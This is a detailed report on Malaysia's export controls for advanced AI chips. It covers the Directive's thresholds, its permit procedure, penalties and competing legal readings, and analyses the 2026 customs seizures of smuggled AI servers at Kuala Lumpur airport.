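Copying the US categories saves shippers a lot of work. Nvidia and its competitors already give their products a US Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a product numbered 3A090 or 4A090 should fall under 3U090 or 4U090 in Malaysia. MITI's guideline tells companies to use the ECCN and the manufacturer's specifications as a reference, and a permit application must include the manufacturer's classification. That classification is particularly helpful for performance density, which depends on die area, a figure data sheets seldom give. Copying also meant Malaysia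 didn't have to set its own performance thresholds, which would have taken expertise and probably invited lobbying.

The copy is incomplete, however. These are the main differences from the American text of February 2025:

- **High-bandwidth memory.** The US also controls the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Annex I does not cover this memory when somebody ships it on its own.
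- **Chips from contract manufacturers.** When a contract chipmaker or packaging company ships an advanced processor, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data centre chip. The company can overcome this in several ways, for instance by showing that an approved packager found fewer than 30 billion transistors in it. (An A100 has 54 billion.) Malaysia has no such presumption, despite its large packaging industry.
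- **Strong gaming cards.** In the US, a card like the RTX 5090 may qualify for a licence exception, which lets a seller ship it without an individual licence. Annex I puts it in the same position as an H100.
- **Software and technical know-how.** The US has related controls on both, while Annex I covers only hardware.

The split between paragraphs a and b comes from the original US rule, which required a licence to send the stronger group anywhere in the world but the weaker group only to certain countries. Malaysia makes no such distinction, and MITI's guideline merges the two corresponding paragraphs of 4U090 into one without changing what is covered.

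### When the United States changes its thresholds

Annex I contains the American numbers but doesn't refer to the American rule, so changes to that rule don't automatically apply in Malaysia, and MITI has to decide whether to adopt them.

The US has already rewritten its thresholds once. The first version, from October 2022, applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed requirement and adopted the present thresholds, which cover the A800. A country that had copied the 2022 version and never updated it would still have let the A800 through.

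The H20 was also missing from the annex that MITI issued in July 2025. Three months earlier, the US government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China because of its fast memory and links, neither of which affects TPP. The annex does not measure memory or links. The US later began granting licences for the H20, so the gap matters less now, but fast memory is very useful for running finished AI models, and a future chip could be left out for the same reason.

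American changes in 2026 have mostly concerned who may buy chips and how, not which chips are controlled. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased licensing for some sales to China without removing any chip from the control list. In April, it gave chip designers until 31 December to apply for approved status (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Malaysia has no equivalent, because MITI never copied the presumption about contract manufacturers. Morrison Foerster's account of the November rule describes stricter conditions for overcoming that presumption and mentions no new chip thresholds. The Malaysian and American thresholds therefore still seem to match.

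If the US later lowered its thresholds, newly controlled chips could leave Malaysia without coming under Annex I. If it raised them, Malaysia would still control chips that the US no longer controlled. The Directive calls for a re-export licence from the country of origin with every permit application, and the US would no longer issue one for those chips.

MITI can presumably correct a mismatch by revising the Directive, which would be quicker than changing a law. It updated the Directive on 8 December 2025, although the text still has its original date of 14 July and marks no amendments. The update does not appear to have changed which products are covered. Rahmat Lim's August 2025 summary lists the same nine categories, and Baker McKenzie's account of the July text describes the same exception for chips below 4800.

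MITI's promised review had not added the chips to the Strategic Items List by July 2026. Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the control that month, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) still describes advanced AI chips as "unlisted" goods.

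## What must a shipper do, and what are the penalties?

A company must notify MITI at least 30 days before sending advanced AI chips out of or through Malaysia, and must get a permit if the ministry asks for one. A company that knowingly skips these steps faces a fine of up to RM20 million.

For example, a data centre near Kuala Lumpur might sell ten used servers, each holding eight H100s, to a cloud company in Bangkok with no Chinese owner, and book them on a flight for 1 October 2026.

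### From the data sheet to the permit

The seller first checks the chip against Annex I, which puts servers with H100s in category 4U090. Ordinary export procedures apply to a product clearly below the thresholds. A seller who can't tell whether a product is below them must still fill in the form.

The seller emails the AI Chip Assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat by 1 September. Lawyers question whether the law requires this of a seller who suspects no forbidden use, but MITI's industry guideline makes no exception for one.

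The form is short. After its own contact details, the seller enters:

- **The chip:** model, manufacturer, country of origin, quantity, Annex I category and intended use, and whether the country of origin has authorised the re-export.
- **The end user:** name, address and country, whether it is a military body, and whether anyone has "sanctioned/flagged" it. The seller also states whether it has attached documents verifying the end user.
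- **The end use:** commercial, research, military or other, with a description.
- **The route:** export, transit or transhipment, the airports or ports, the final destination, the dates, and the carrier and tracking number if there are any.

The seller signs a declaration that all this information is true to the best of its knowledge, and attaches technical specifications and the American classification number.

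The form has no space for serial numbers, which would help officers match a server they find later to the one in the application. It also has no space for the companies that buy and resell the servers on the way to the end user, or for the end user's parent company. The parent matters because a Chinese-owned buyer needs a US licence in any country, and a Malaysian official who relied on the form alone could miss the Chinese ownership.

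The seller then waits for an email from the Secretariat. The guideline sets no deadline for the reply and does not allow the seller to treat silence as approval. Under section 12, as drafted in Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, officials can allow the shipment, forbid it, or require a permit for it.

If the Secretariat asks for a permit, the seller submits a second application with more documents, probably including an end-use statement, a signed account of what the buyer will do with the goods. A 2017 amendment made the statement optional unless MITI asks for it, according to Conventus Law (2017), but MITI's *STA 2010 : End-Use Statement (Form 5)* still requires one with every application. In May 2025, MITI told exporters of listed goods that it would process applications within five working days, according to its *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* (2025). At that speed, the seller could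 have its permit in time for the flight.

After the shipment, every permit holder must also submit a Delivery Verification Statement, according to the same web page. The statement confirms delivery, but it wouldn't reveal that the buyer in Bangkok had resold the servers a month later.

For cargo that only passes through Malaysia, the 30-day notice requirement may be harder to meet than the form is to complete. Freight companies can change a route shortly before departure, and a shipper who learns only a week ahead that the crates will stop in Kuala Lumpur has already missed the deadline.

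### How the permit depends on American paperwork

The Directive requires two documents with every permit application, the manufacturer's classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin. The licence matters more because it makes MITI's decision depend on a decision by officials in Washington.

If the buyer were in Shenzhen instead of Bangkok, the seller would need a US re-export licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. Without that licence, the Malaysian application would be incomplete. The Directive does not mention China, but this requirement rules out lawful shipments from Malaysia to China for nearly all the chips the Directive covers. It also means MITI does not have to refuse Chinese buyers itself.

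A US licence does not guarantee a Malaysian permit. Malaysia described the control to the WTO as "non-automatic licensing", which means officials can refuse even a complete application.

The sale to Bangkok would generally have needed no US licence in October 2026, so the seller would have had none to attach to the permit application. Read literally, the Directive would prevent the seller from applying for a permit for a shipment the US did not object to.

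MITI evidently did not intend this. The checklist on the assessment form asks for the US re-export licence only "if applicable", and the applicant can tick "No" to the question about re-export authorisation. But that checklist is for the first stage, and the Directive requires the licence at the second stage without that qualification. MITI presumably makes the same allowance at both stages. The guideline does not explain how to prove that no licence is needed, so a careful seller would probably attach the chip's classification, evidence of who owns the buyer, and a letter explaining why the US rules do not require a licence.

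The wording is also awkward for cargo that starts in the US. If servers fly from California to Mumbai with a stop in Kuala Lumpur, US law treats the whole journey as an export to India, so any US licence would be an export licence rather than a re-export licence. MITI would probably accept it, but the Directive does not mention this case.

### Which movements count

Malaysia's 2010 bill defines "export" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term includes taking goods out of the country by land, sea or air, whether or not they have been sold, and loading them onto a vehicle, ship or aircraft for that purpose. The guideline has no exception for repairs, so a data centre that sends a faulty board of H100s to a workshop abroad would apparently have to follow the same procedure.

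"Bringing in transit" means bringing goods into Malaysia in order to take them out again, whether or not they leave the aircraft. The bill excludes foreign ships and aircraft that merely pass through in accordance with international law. A container ship that sails through the Strait of Malacca without calling at a Malaysian port therefore needs no permit for any servers on board.

Transhipment has a narrower legal meaning. The goods must change vessel or aircraft, or go back onto the same one, under a single document that covers the whole journey, such as a through air waybill. A trader who brings servers in under one waybill and sends them out under another is not transhipping them in this sense, but he is still exporting them, so the permit rule still applies.

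The guideline expressly covers free industrial and free commercial zones. Trucking servers from a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur to the airport's free zone is not an export, because they stay in the country, as MITI's *Circular on Movement of Strategic/Unlisted Items* (2012) explains. Anyone who then sends them abroad from the zone needs a permit.

The 2017 amendment also added a presumption that goods have been exported once customs has cleared them to leave, or once they are on board a vessel or aircraft that is about to depart. Officers can therefore treat cargo as an illegal export before the plane takes off.

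### Who is responsible

Anyone who intends to export or tranship the chips, or bring them in transit, must give notice. MITI addressed the Directive to exporters "including intermediary companies, freight forwarders and other relevant stakeholders". (A freight forwarder arranges transport for other companies' goods.) In the example, neither the seller nor its forwarder can assume that the other has sent the form, because the Directive and the guideline don't specify which of them must send it.

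A person can be responsible for the servers without owning them, because the 2010 bill defines "owner" to include an importer, consignee or agent, and anyone who possesses or controls the goods. The bill also applies to people outside Malaysia, whatever their nationality, so a trader in Dubai who arranges an unlawful transhipment through Kuala Lumpur can commit an offence without visiting the country.

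The chip rule was a substantial change for freight companies. In 2017, Parliament excused businesses that only provide transport from registering as brokers of strategic goods, but that exemption does not cover the chip rule. In MITI's *Announcements* (2025), the Secretariat told forwarders that the Directive made them legally liable for compliance. It invited them to a one-day workshop on 2 October 2025, organised with the US State Department and limited to 40 places.

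MITI expects companies to look for warning signs before they submit the form:

- a large transaction with a new or unknown company
- goods going to a free zone with no clear onward destination
- a shell company as the buyer
- an unusually high number of chips for a data centre, with no clear purpose

These are signs of diversion more than of a weapons programme, which suggests MITI was mainly worried about smuggling. The guideline doesn't define "large" or "unusually high", so companies have to judge for themselves. In W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban on sales* (2025), the law firm Wong & Partners advised exporters to keep records of their checks, because a company that made no enquiries can't simply claim it knew nothing.

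### One permit for several shipments

A company that ships chips often may not need a separate permit each time. MITI's *STA Consultation Day Slides 2016* (2016) list the main types:

| Permit | What it covers | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use | One shipment to one country | 6 months |
| Bulk | Several shipments to one country | 2 years |
| Multiple-use | Several shipments to several countries | 2 years |

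The last two are only for companies with an approved Internal Compliance Programme, a set of procedures for checking that their transactions comply with the Strategic Trade Act. Under the guideline, these companies can apply for a permit covering multiple shipments of AI chips, but officials decide case by case. A one-off seller like the data centre would almost certainly need a single-use permit.

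Permits that cover several shipments save regular traders a lot of work, but officials might not examine each buyer again for every shipment. MITI can limit that risk by attaching conditions to a permit, and the 2010 bill allows it to suspend or revoke the permit at any time if the holder breaks them. The holder may not let another company use the permit.

### Penalties

The guideline gives these maximum penalties for failing to notify:

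| Offender | With intent or knowledge | Without intent or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both |
| Company | A fine of RM20 million | A fine of RM10 million |

Going by the wording of the 2010 bill, "knowledge" here means knowing that shipping the goods without a permit is unlawful. The shipper need not know what the buyer will do with the chips. A forwarder that has never heard of the Directive can still commit the lesser offence.

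Parliament originally set most of these figures as minimums. A company that knowingly broke the law had to pay at least RM20 million, and businesses complained that the courts had to punish minor and serious offenders alike. The 2017 amendment kept the amounts but made them maximums, so RM20 million is now the most such a company can be fined for one offence.

That is about $4.8 million, or 40 per cent of the value of the servers that customs seized in October 2026. For a large shipment, the fine alone may not deter much. The bill also provides for forfeiture, and losing the servers could cost the owner more than the fine. A court can also bar an offender from holding permits, even for life, which would hurt an established freight company much more than a shell company set up for a single deal.

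Since June 2022, officials have been able to offer an out-of-court settlement to someone who commits an offence unintentionally, if the public prosecutor consents in writing. The payment can be up to half the maximum fine, so a company would pay at most RM5 million. Anyone who falsely declares the chips may also face penalties under other Malaysian laws.

### How many permits has MITI issued?

MITI does not appear to have published figures on the notifications it has received under the Directive or the permits it has granted or refused. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 deputy minister Sim Tze Tzin described to Parliament an official review of re-exported chips. Permit records would be of limited help in that review because a smuggler would not have applied for a permit.

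Even so, application figures would be useful. If hundreds of companies had applied, the procedure would at least be a normal part of business. A handful of applications would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that few chips leave Malaysia or that many leave without permits. The 2010 bill requires the Strategic Trade Controller to keep a register of permit holders and open it to public inspection, subject to conditions the Controller sets. Someone might be able to count permits from the register, but it would not show refusals or notifications that never led to a permit.

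## Does every shipment need a permit?

The law as worded probably does not require a permit for every shipment, although MITI expects companies to notify it of each one. The ministry caused the confusion by describing the rule in three inconsistent ways.

| MITI document | Who must give notice | Who needs a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Anyone who knows or suspects that the chips "will be misused, or used for a restricted activity" | Everyone, for "all exports, tranships and transits" of US-origin chips |
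| Directive | Anyone who knows or "has reasonable grounds to suspect" a link to a restricted activity (paragraph 3) | "Any person who intends" to ship "such Advanced AI Chips" (paragraph 5) |
| Industry guideline | Anyone whose product meets the specification, or might meet it | Anyone the Strategic Trade Secretariat tells to apply |

MITI's press statement contradicts itself within two sentences. It says that every AI chip shipment needs a permit, then describes section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the rule's legal basis, as a duty for people who know or suspect something about a shipment.

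Paragraph 5 of MITI's Directive probably requires a permit only for the suspicious chips described in paragraph 3, although it can be read as covering every shipment. It refers to "such" chips, which may mean only those suspicious ones. The shipper also applies for the permit after MITI has decided whether to allow the shipment, and MITI has nothing to decide until someone gives notice.

Even under MITI's guideline, some shipments can go without a permit, because officials review each form and may decide that none is needed. The dispute is over whether a company that suspects nothing must submit the form.

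### How section 12 works

The Strategic Trade Act treats goods differently depending on whether they are on the Strategic Items List. Under section 9, as drafted in Malaysia's 2010 bill, nobody may export, tranship or bring in transit a listed item without a permit, regardless of what the shipper knows about the buyer. For unlisted items, the shipper's duty under section 12 depends on what somebody might do with the goods.

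Under the bill, a shipper must give notice if MITI has informed it that the goods will or may serve a restricted activity, or if the shipper knows this from another source or has reason to believe it. MITI's *FAQ* on the Act lists the same triggers, so Parliament's 2017 amendments seem not to have changed them. In one FAQ answer, MITI writes that unlisted items need a permit, but in another it writes that products off the list "do not require a permit".

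The Act uses "unlisted item" only for goods that are not on the Strategic Items List but could be used in a restricted activity. A sofa is therefore not an "unlisted item", even though it is not on the list.

The definition of a restricted activity has two parts. The first covers anything that supports the development, production, use, storage or spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD) and their delivery systems, such as missiles. It has no exception for countries that possess nuclear weapons legally, so work on China's or America's arsenal counts. Most other military uses of AI, such as in tanks or surveillance systems, fall outside the definition. MITI's guideline describes the Directive as a control on chips with "potential military or WMD applications", but "military" is not part of the legal test.

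The second half, "participation in transactions with persons engaged in such activities", is potentially much wider, because the transaction itself need not involve weapons. A cloud company that rents computing time to a missile maker for its payroll is taking part in such a transaction.

The 2010 bill required notice only of an intention to "export" unlisted goods, while the Directive also covers transhipment and transit. The difference probably matters little, because loading transhipped cargo onto an outbound aircraft counts as exporting under the bill. A defence lawyer might still raise it, because other parts of the bill list export, transhipment and transit separately.

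### The case for notice only on suspicion

Reading paragraph 3 of the Directive as a duty to report every shipment means ignoring the word "if". The structure of the Act also supports a narrower reading. To list an item, the minister has to publish an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal. If the Strategic Trade Controller could get the same result by issuing a directive about unlisted goods, the minister would hardly ever need to list anything.

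MITI has also used nearly identical wording for more ordinary goods. According to its announcements, it issued a section 12 directive on bearings in December 2024, with the same two conditions about knowledge and suspicion. The directive covered four customs codes that include most ordinary ball and roller bearings. If a directive applied to every shipment of the products it names, a factory would have to give 30 days' notice before exporting a box of bearings for washing machines, which MITI is unlikely to have wanted.

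Failing to give notice is also a crime that can lead to prison. When the meaning of a criminal law is truly in doubt, courts in common-law countries, including Malaysia, traditionally interpret it in favour of the accused. A ministry cannot broaden an offence by issuing a press release.

Both law firms that examined the question in 2025 took the narrower view of the text. Rahmat Lim concluded in August that shippers need not notify MITI if they neither know of a weapons link nor have reasonable grounds to suspect one. It therefore tells companies to send the form if both the product meets the specification and the shipment may involve a restricted activity, while the guideline has only the first condition.

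Baker McKenzie also concluded that the control depends on a potential link to weapons. It left open how closely MITI would examine exports for other purposes, such as sales to Chinese technology companies for AI applications. Neither firm ruled out that MITI would be stricter in practice than the text requires.

### The case for notice of every shipment

The best legal argument for the wider reading relies on a condition in section 12 that the Directive leaves out. Under that section, a shipper must give notice once the authorities have informed it that an item may serve a restricted activity. MITI addressed the Directive to all exporters, and its first paragraph describes advanced AI chips as items that "may be used in a restricted activity". On this argument, MITI informed every exporter by issuing the Directive, so they must all give notice.

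That argument is clever but has problems. The first paragraph only repeats the Act's definition of an unlisted item. If that counted as informing the shipper, the other two triggers would have no purpose for any product named in a directive. Export control laws elsewhere, including the EU's, have a similar trigger, which officials normally use to warn a particular company about a particular deal. If the Controller had wanted to invoke Malaysia's version against everyone, she could have said so in paragraph 3.

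The Directive requires a shipper to suspect that a restricted use is intended or "likely". The 2010 bill sets a lower test, requiring notice if the shipper has reason to believe that the item "will or may" serve a restricted activity. Another argument for covering every shipment is that any H100 meets the bill's test, because it can simulate a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a missile, and any buyer might resell it. But almost any powerful computer would meet that test too.

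The wider reading better explains why MITI issued the Directive. Section 12 already applied to AI chips before July 2025. MITI's FAQ gives general category codes for unlisted goods, including 3U999 for electronics and 4U999 for computers, and an exporter who suspected that servers were going to a weapons laboratory should have used them. If the Directive covers only suspicious shipments, it added new codes and precise thresholds but hardly any new duty. That would be a modest step towards MITI's stated purpose, to "close regulatory gaps", though it may have been all MITI could do without listing the chips.

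The form is the clearest evidence of what MITI wants. It has boxes for commercial use, research and data centres, which few people would tick if only shippers who suspected a weapons link had to fill it in. It has no question about whether the applicant knows of or suspects a restricted activity, even though the duty to give notice under paragraph 3 depends on that.

People outside the ministry have often accepted the strict version without question. Global Trade Alert's *Malaysia* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, describes the Directive simply as "requiring a licence" for exports, transit and transhipment.

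The narrower reading fits the law better, although the wider one is closer to MITI's policy. A legitimate company has little reason to rely on the narrower reading. It can fill in a short form and wait 30 days instead of risking a fine of up to RM10 million, which applies even to unintentional offences. The uncertainty matters more to prosecutors, who have to convince a court. MITI kept the condition in paragraph 3 when it updated the Directive in December 2025.

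### Chips from outside the United States

MITI's press statement covers only chips "of US origin". The Directive names no country, and both law firms pointed out that it applies wherever the chips come from. The statement is therefore more lenient than the Directive about origin, though it is stricter about what the shipper must know.

The difference could affect Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs roughly 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 5,100, above the highest threshold in Annex I. If a Malaysian data centre sent servers with this chip to another country, the rule as MITI announced it would not cover the shipment, but the Directive would if the data centre had reason to suspect a weapons link. The Directive should prevail, because the Controller issued it under powers in the Act, while the press statement only describes the Directive.

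The paperwork does not settle whether the rule covers only US chips. The form has a blank space for the chip's country of origin, which would be unnecessary if the answer always had to be the United States. But the only re-export licence on its checklist is a US one. The Directive requires a re-export licence from "originating countries", without naming any, and MITI has not explained what a shipper should attach if the country of origin does not issue one.

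Neither document defines origin. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan have made most of them, so a customs officer who went by place of manufacture might not consider an H100 American. MITI presumably meant chips controlled by US export law, which also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. Otherwise, the announcement would leave out much of what it was supposed to cover.

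### What Malaysia told the WTO

The WTO's *Malaysia* (2026), a list of about 50 restrictions that the government submitted on 17 July 2026, gives another official description of the rule. The list also includes controls on toxic waste, endangered animals and imitation hand grenades. WTO members generally may not restrict exports except through taxes, so they report their other restrictions and the exceptions that justify them.

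The WTO's entry on AI chips describes the measure as "non-automatic licensing for the export of unlisted strategic goods". This sounds like a permit system for every shipment, and it fits how MITI has run the rule since 2025. The entry also doesn't limit the measure to American chips.

The label is weak evidence, however, because Malaysia also used it for bearings, as the WTO's *Malaysia #11043 (v.1)* (2026) shows. It is much more likely that the government applies the label to any control that can lead to a permit than that it means to license every shipment of bearings.

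Malaysia's justifications fit the narrower reading slightly better. It cited the WTO exceptions for security and for protecting human, animal or plant life or health. It also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires countries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. These are natural reasons for stopping a shipment to a weapons programme. The life and health exception is harder to apply to a shopping company's servers, although the security exception might cover them. Malaysia left the space for affected trading partners blank, so the entry does not mention China.

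MITI promised to consider listing the chips, but the notification shows that Malaysia still reported them as unlisted a year after the Directive. Listed strategic goods have a separate entry (an earlier version is the WTO's *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)*, 2023). MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the latest change to the Strategic Items List to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the rule began. By the time of the notification, the government was treating the stopgap as a standing measure and reporting it to its trading partners.

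### A shipment for a Chinese shopping assistant

Suppose a trader in Kuala Lumpur sells 20 servers with H200 chips to a company in Shenzhen that runs an AI shopping assistant. As far as the trader knows, the company has no military customers. He has no US licence, so the shipment breaks American law. He books the servers on a flight without sending a form to MITI.

If only suspicious shipments need a permit, the trader has committed no offence under section 12. Neither evading American export controls nor using a chatbot to sell shoes is a restricted activity. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew of a weapons link or had reason to suspect one. Secret messages and a false destination would show that he was hiding something, but the obvious explanation would be the American restrictions. The prosecutor would need evidence about the buyer, such as its contract with a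 missile maker or a warning the trader had received about it.

If the rule covers every shipment, the prosecutor's job is much easier. The chips exceed the thresholds, the trader was about to send them abroad, and he gave no notice. The prosecutor would still have to show that MITI had "informed" him. A forwarder who attended MITI's online briefing on the Directive in August 2025 could hardly deny that. A trader in another country might claim he had never heard of the rule, and the court would have to decide whether publishing a directive on a website counts as informing him. Under either reading, ignorance of the rule can also reduce the offence to the lesser one.

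With small changes to the facts, both readings can lead to the same result. If the US had blacklisted the buyer for missile work and the trader knew it, he would have reasonable grounds for suspicion and would have to give notice. A blacklisting for surveillance would not be enough by itself. If the buyer were a large cloud company, the second half of the definition might matter, since one of its many customers could well be a university with a missile laboratory. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that the trader had reason to connect these chips with that customer.

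Under the narrower reading, the rule would also have the awkward effect of stopping a cautious trader but not one who had never looked into his buyer. If the trader sent the form to be safe, MITI could ask for a permit application, and the Directive would require an American re-export licence that he almost certainly could not get. If he suspected nothing and did not send the form, he could ship the servers without breaking section 12.

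Prosecutors may be able to avoid the question, because someone who describes AI servers as something else on a customs form can face charges for the false description, whatever section 12 requires. The servers seized in October 2026 were falsely described, so the court in that case may never rule on who must give notice.

### What would change if Malaysia listed the chips

Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would settle the dispute, because section 9 would then require a permit for every shipment.

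| What a prosecutor must prove | Unlisted, notice only on suspicion | Unlisted, notice of every shipment | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips meet the technical description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shipper knew or had reason to suspect a weapons link | Yes | No | No |
| MITI had informed the shipper | No | Probably | No |
| What the shipper failed to do | Give notice | Give notice | Get a permit |

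Section 12 of the 2010 bill makes it an offence to fail to give notice. It does not expressly punish somebody who gives notice, is refused and ships the chips anyway, although other laws might. Section 9 directly prohibits shipping a listed item without a permit.

Listing would make convictions easier without raising the penalties, which are the same under the bill for listed and unlisted goods. It would probably also end the argument about origin, since the list describes goods by their technical features. Section 7 of the bill gives the Controller the final say on whether an item belongs to a listed class, so she could settle disputes about individual products, which might help owners of gaming computers.

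Listing the chips would also affect brokers. A middleman in Kuala Lumpur who arranges a sale from Taiwan to Shenzhen never brings the chips into Malaysia, so the Directive does not apply to him. The Act's rules on brokers apply only to listed items. Listing would require him to register with the authorities if he knew or suspected that the chips were meant for a restricted activity. That requirement might not last, since MITI proposed in January 2025 to limit registration to brokers of military goods, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*.

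The minister can list an item by publishing an order, without a vote in Parliament, and the bill does not require proof that the item has been used in a weapon. MITI's January 2025 proposals would let the ministry announce changes to the list without an order in the Gazette. MITI hoped the proposals would take effect on 1 January 2026 if the legislation passed in time.

Procedure therefore does not explain why the chips were still unlisted a year after MITI promised its review. One possible reason is that MITI says the list reflects international export control agreements and UN resolutions, while the AI chip thresholds come from the US alone. Listing the chips would make it harder for Malaysia to maintain that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral rules. MITI may also see little need to hurry while most legitimate companies send in the form anyway.

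The Act offers another way to control sales to particular buyers. Under section 8 of the bill, the minister can designate a company as a restricted end-user by naming it in the Gazette. Anyone who wants to send that company goods, listed or unlisted, then needs a special permit, whether or not they suspect anything. Malaysia could use this against a Chinese company without listing any chips, but naming the company publicly would be an unfriendly act towards a major investor. A smuggler could also get round the rule by putting a different company's name on the paperwork.

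## What did customs seize in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in a warehouse in the airport's free zone. They valued the servers at about RM49.5 million. They suspect that the shipment is linked to the same syndicate they blame for 72 servers seized there in June. Officials have not said which chips the servers contain, who was buying them or where they were going.

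### The October shipment

The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, announced the seizure at a press conference on 28 October. The servers had arrived from one Asian country and were about to leave for another without the necessary permit, according to AsiaOne. The paperwork described them as electronic components. To help with the investigation, customs had called in a Malaysian company that facilitated the shipment.

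*Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, gives further details from the national news agency Bernama. Officers inspected the warehouse at around 11.30 a.m., and all the servers had arrived under one air waybill, the transport document for an air shipment. The permit rule covers both transhipments and exports, and which of these the cargo legally was depends on whether that waybill also covered the flight out.

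Customs alleges that the description was meant to avoid detection, but no court has yet considered the allegation. A server is made of electronic components, so the label was vague as well as misleading. Customs codes distinguish complete computers from parts, and an officer who searched the declarations for servers would probably have missed this one. The crates would have been harder to explain. If these were typical eight-chip machines, the 30 of them weighed more than three tonnes, and anyone who opened a crate would have seen a finished computer.

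Customs said the syndicate sent the servers through Malaysia to ensure that "there would be no restrictions imposed" on the way to the next destination, according to Fortune. This is puzzling, because Malaysia had been restricting such shipments for 15 months. Customs may have meant that authorities in the first country would have asked more questions about a direct shipment to the real destination, whereas servers bound for Malaysia could pass for data centre supplies. The department had given almost the same explanation in June, under a different airport director, so this may be its general view of such cases rather than something investigators learned about this cargo.

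Nearly everything known about the October case comes from that one press conference. AsiaOne published the Reuters report, and Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) also credits Reuters, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

### The June shipment

The earlier case was very similar. At about 4.30 p.m. on 5 June 2026, officers seized 72 servers in the same part of the airport, officially called the Free Commercial Zone. Zulkifli Muhammad, then the airport's customs director, announced the seizure three weeks later, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). He valued the servers at RM52.92 million, including duties and taxes. They had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, and the syndicate had declared them as computer components.

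Business Today's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) adds that customs had asked a local logistics company to assist. Zulkifli would not say where the servers had come from, where the chips were made or where the cargo was going.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 5 June, about 4.30 p.m. | 15 October, about 11.30 a.m. |
| Announcement | 26 June | 28 October |
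| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.92 million, including duties and taxes | About RM49.5 million, tax treatment not stated |
| Value per server | RM735,000 | RM1.65 million |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Route | From one Asian country to another | From one Asian country to another |
| Malaysian company | A logistics company, asked to assist | A company that facilitated the shipment, called in to assist |
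| People detained when announced | One | None |

Customs was investigating the June case under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the catch-all control behind the Directive. Zulkifli reminded traders that anyone who intends to export or tranship controlled AI chips, or bring them in transit, must notify MITI at least 30 days ahead. He mentioned no condition about weapons or suspicion, so customs seems to read the rule as covering every shipment. Business Today describes a narrower duty to give advance notice "if there is suspicion of misuse or diversion".

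The difference could matter in court, because the narrower reading requires knowledge or suspicion of a weapons link. Officials do not seem to have publicly alleged such a link in either case. Zulkifli said the servers were believed to fall under controls on unlisted items and restricted activities, which sounds more like a reference to the law than an accusation about the buyer. Malay Mail's headline on the October seizure mentions "potential military uses", but MITI describes advanced AI chips in general in similar terms.

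### One syndicate and five cases

Aspalila said customs suspected the same network in both shipments. According to AsiaOne, she linked the syndicate to at least five cases and seizures of chips worth more than RM100 million in total, but declined to give details. Fortune describes a syndicate behind "five attempted smuggling operations", including one in June, but doesn't make clear whether the October seizure is among them. Popular AI reports that the October seizure was the fifth case in 2026, so there should be three more besides those in June and October.

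Customs does not appear to have announced the other three cases. The June and October seizures come to RM102.42 million together, so if "more than RM100 million" is close to the real total, the other three were worth almost nothing.

There are several ways to make the numbers work:

- **The total could be much higher.** A total of RM150 million is also "more than RM100 million", and would leave RM47.6 million for the other three cases, nearly as much as the October shipment. But a department that had seized that much would have had little reason to understate it.
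- **The other cases could be small.** If the total was just under RM110 million, the three cases were worth up to RM7.6 million together. That would buy about ten servers at the June value, or four or five at the October value.
- **Customs could have opened several cases for one cargo.** It might, for example, count each consignment or each company separately. The October servers came under a single waybill, however, and The Next Web (2026) describes the June cargo as one consignment.
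- **Some attempts may not have led to a seizure.** This would fit the wording in Fortune better than the wording in AsiaOne, which says the cases involved seizures.

Taxes make the subtraction less exact. If the June figure includes Malaysia's usual 10 per cent sales tax and no other duty, the goods were worth RM48.1 million, and the two known seizures come to RM97.6 million. If the total excludes tax, the other three cases must then have added at least RM2.4 million to bring it above RM100 million.

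Small cases are probably the best explanation. The figures do not rule out a large seizure that customs has kept quiet, but they give no particular reason to suspect one.

Customs has not published its evidence that one group was behind the shipments. The two known shipments have a lot in common, including the place, the type of route and the false description, but any smuggler moving servers through a free zone might work in much the same way. Evidence that the same people or bank account paid for both would be far more convincing. So would the involvement of the same Malaysian company, but customs has not named the company in either case.

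The person detained in June may have told investigators about other shipments, which would explain how customs could connect them by October. It is a little surprising, though, that a group would use the same zone and nearly the same false label four months after losing RM53 million of servers. Perhaps it had no better route, or a different group had copied the method.

Malaysian officials call almost any organised smuggling group a "syndicate", so the word adds little information. Zulkifli used it in June for a group that reports of his press conference tied to only one shipment.

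### What the value per server suggests

The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, more than twice the June servers' value of about $180,000. The gap would be wider if only the June figure includes tax.

Both values are much too high for gaming computers. Nvidia launched its strongest gaming card, the RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999, so even eight would cost only about $16,000. The servers almost certainly contained chips made for data centres. It is hard to say more, because customs counted servers, not chips, and a controlled server may hold one AI chip or eight.

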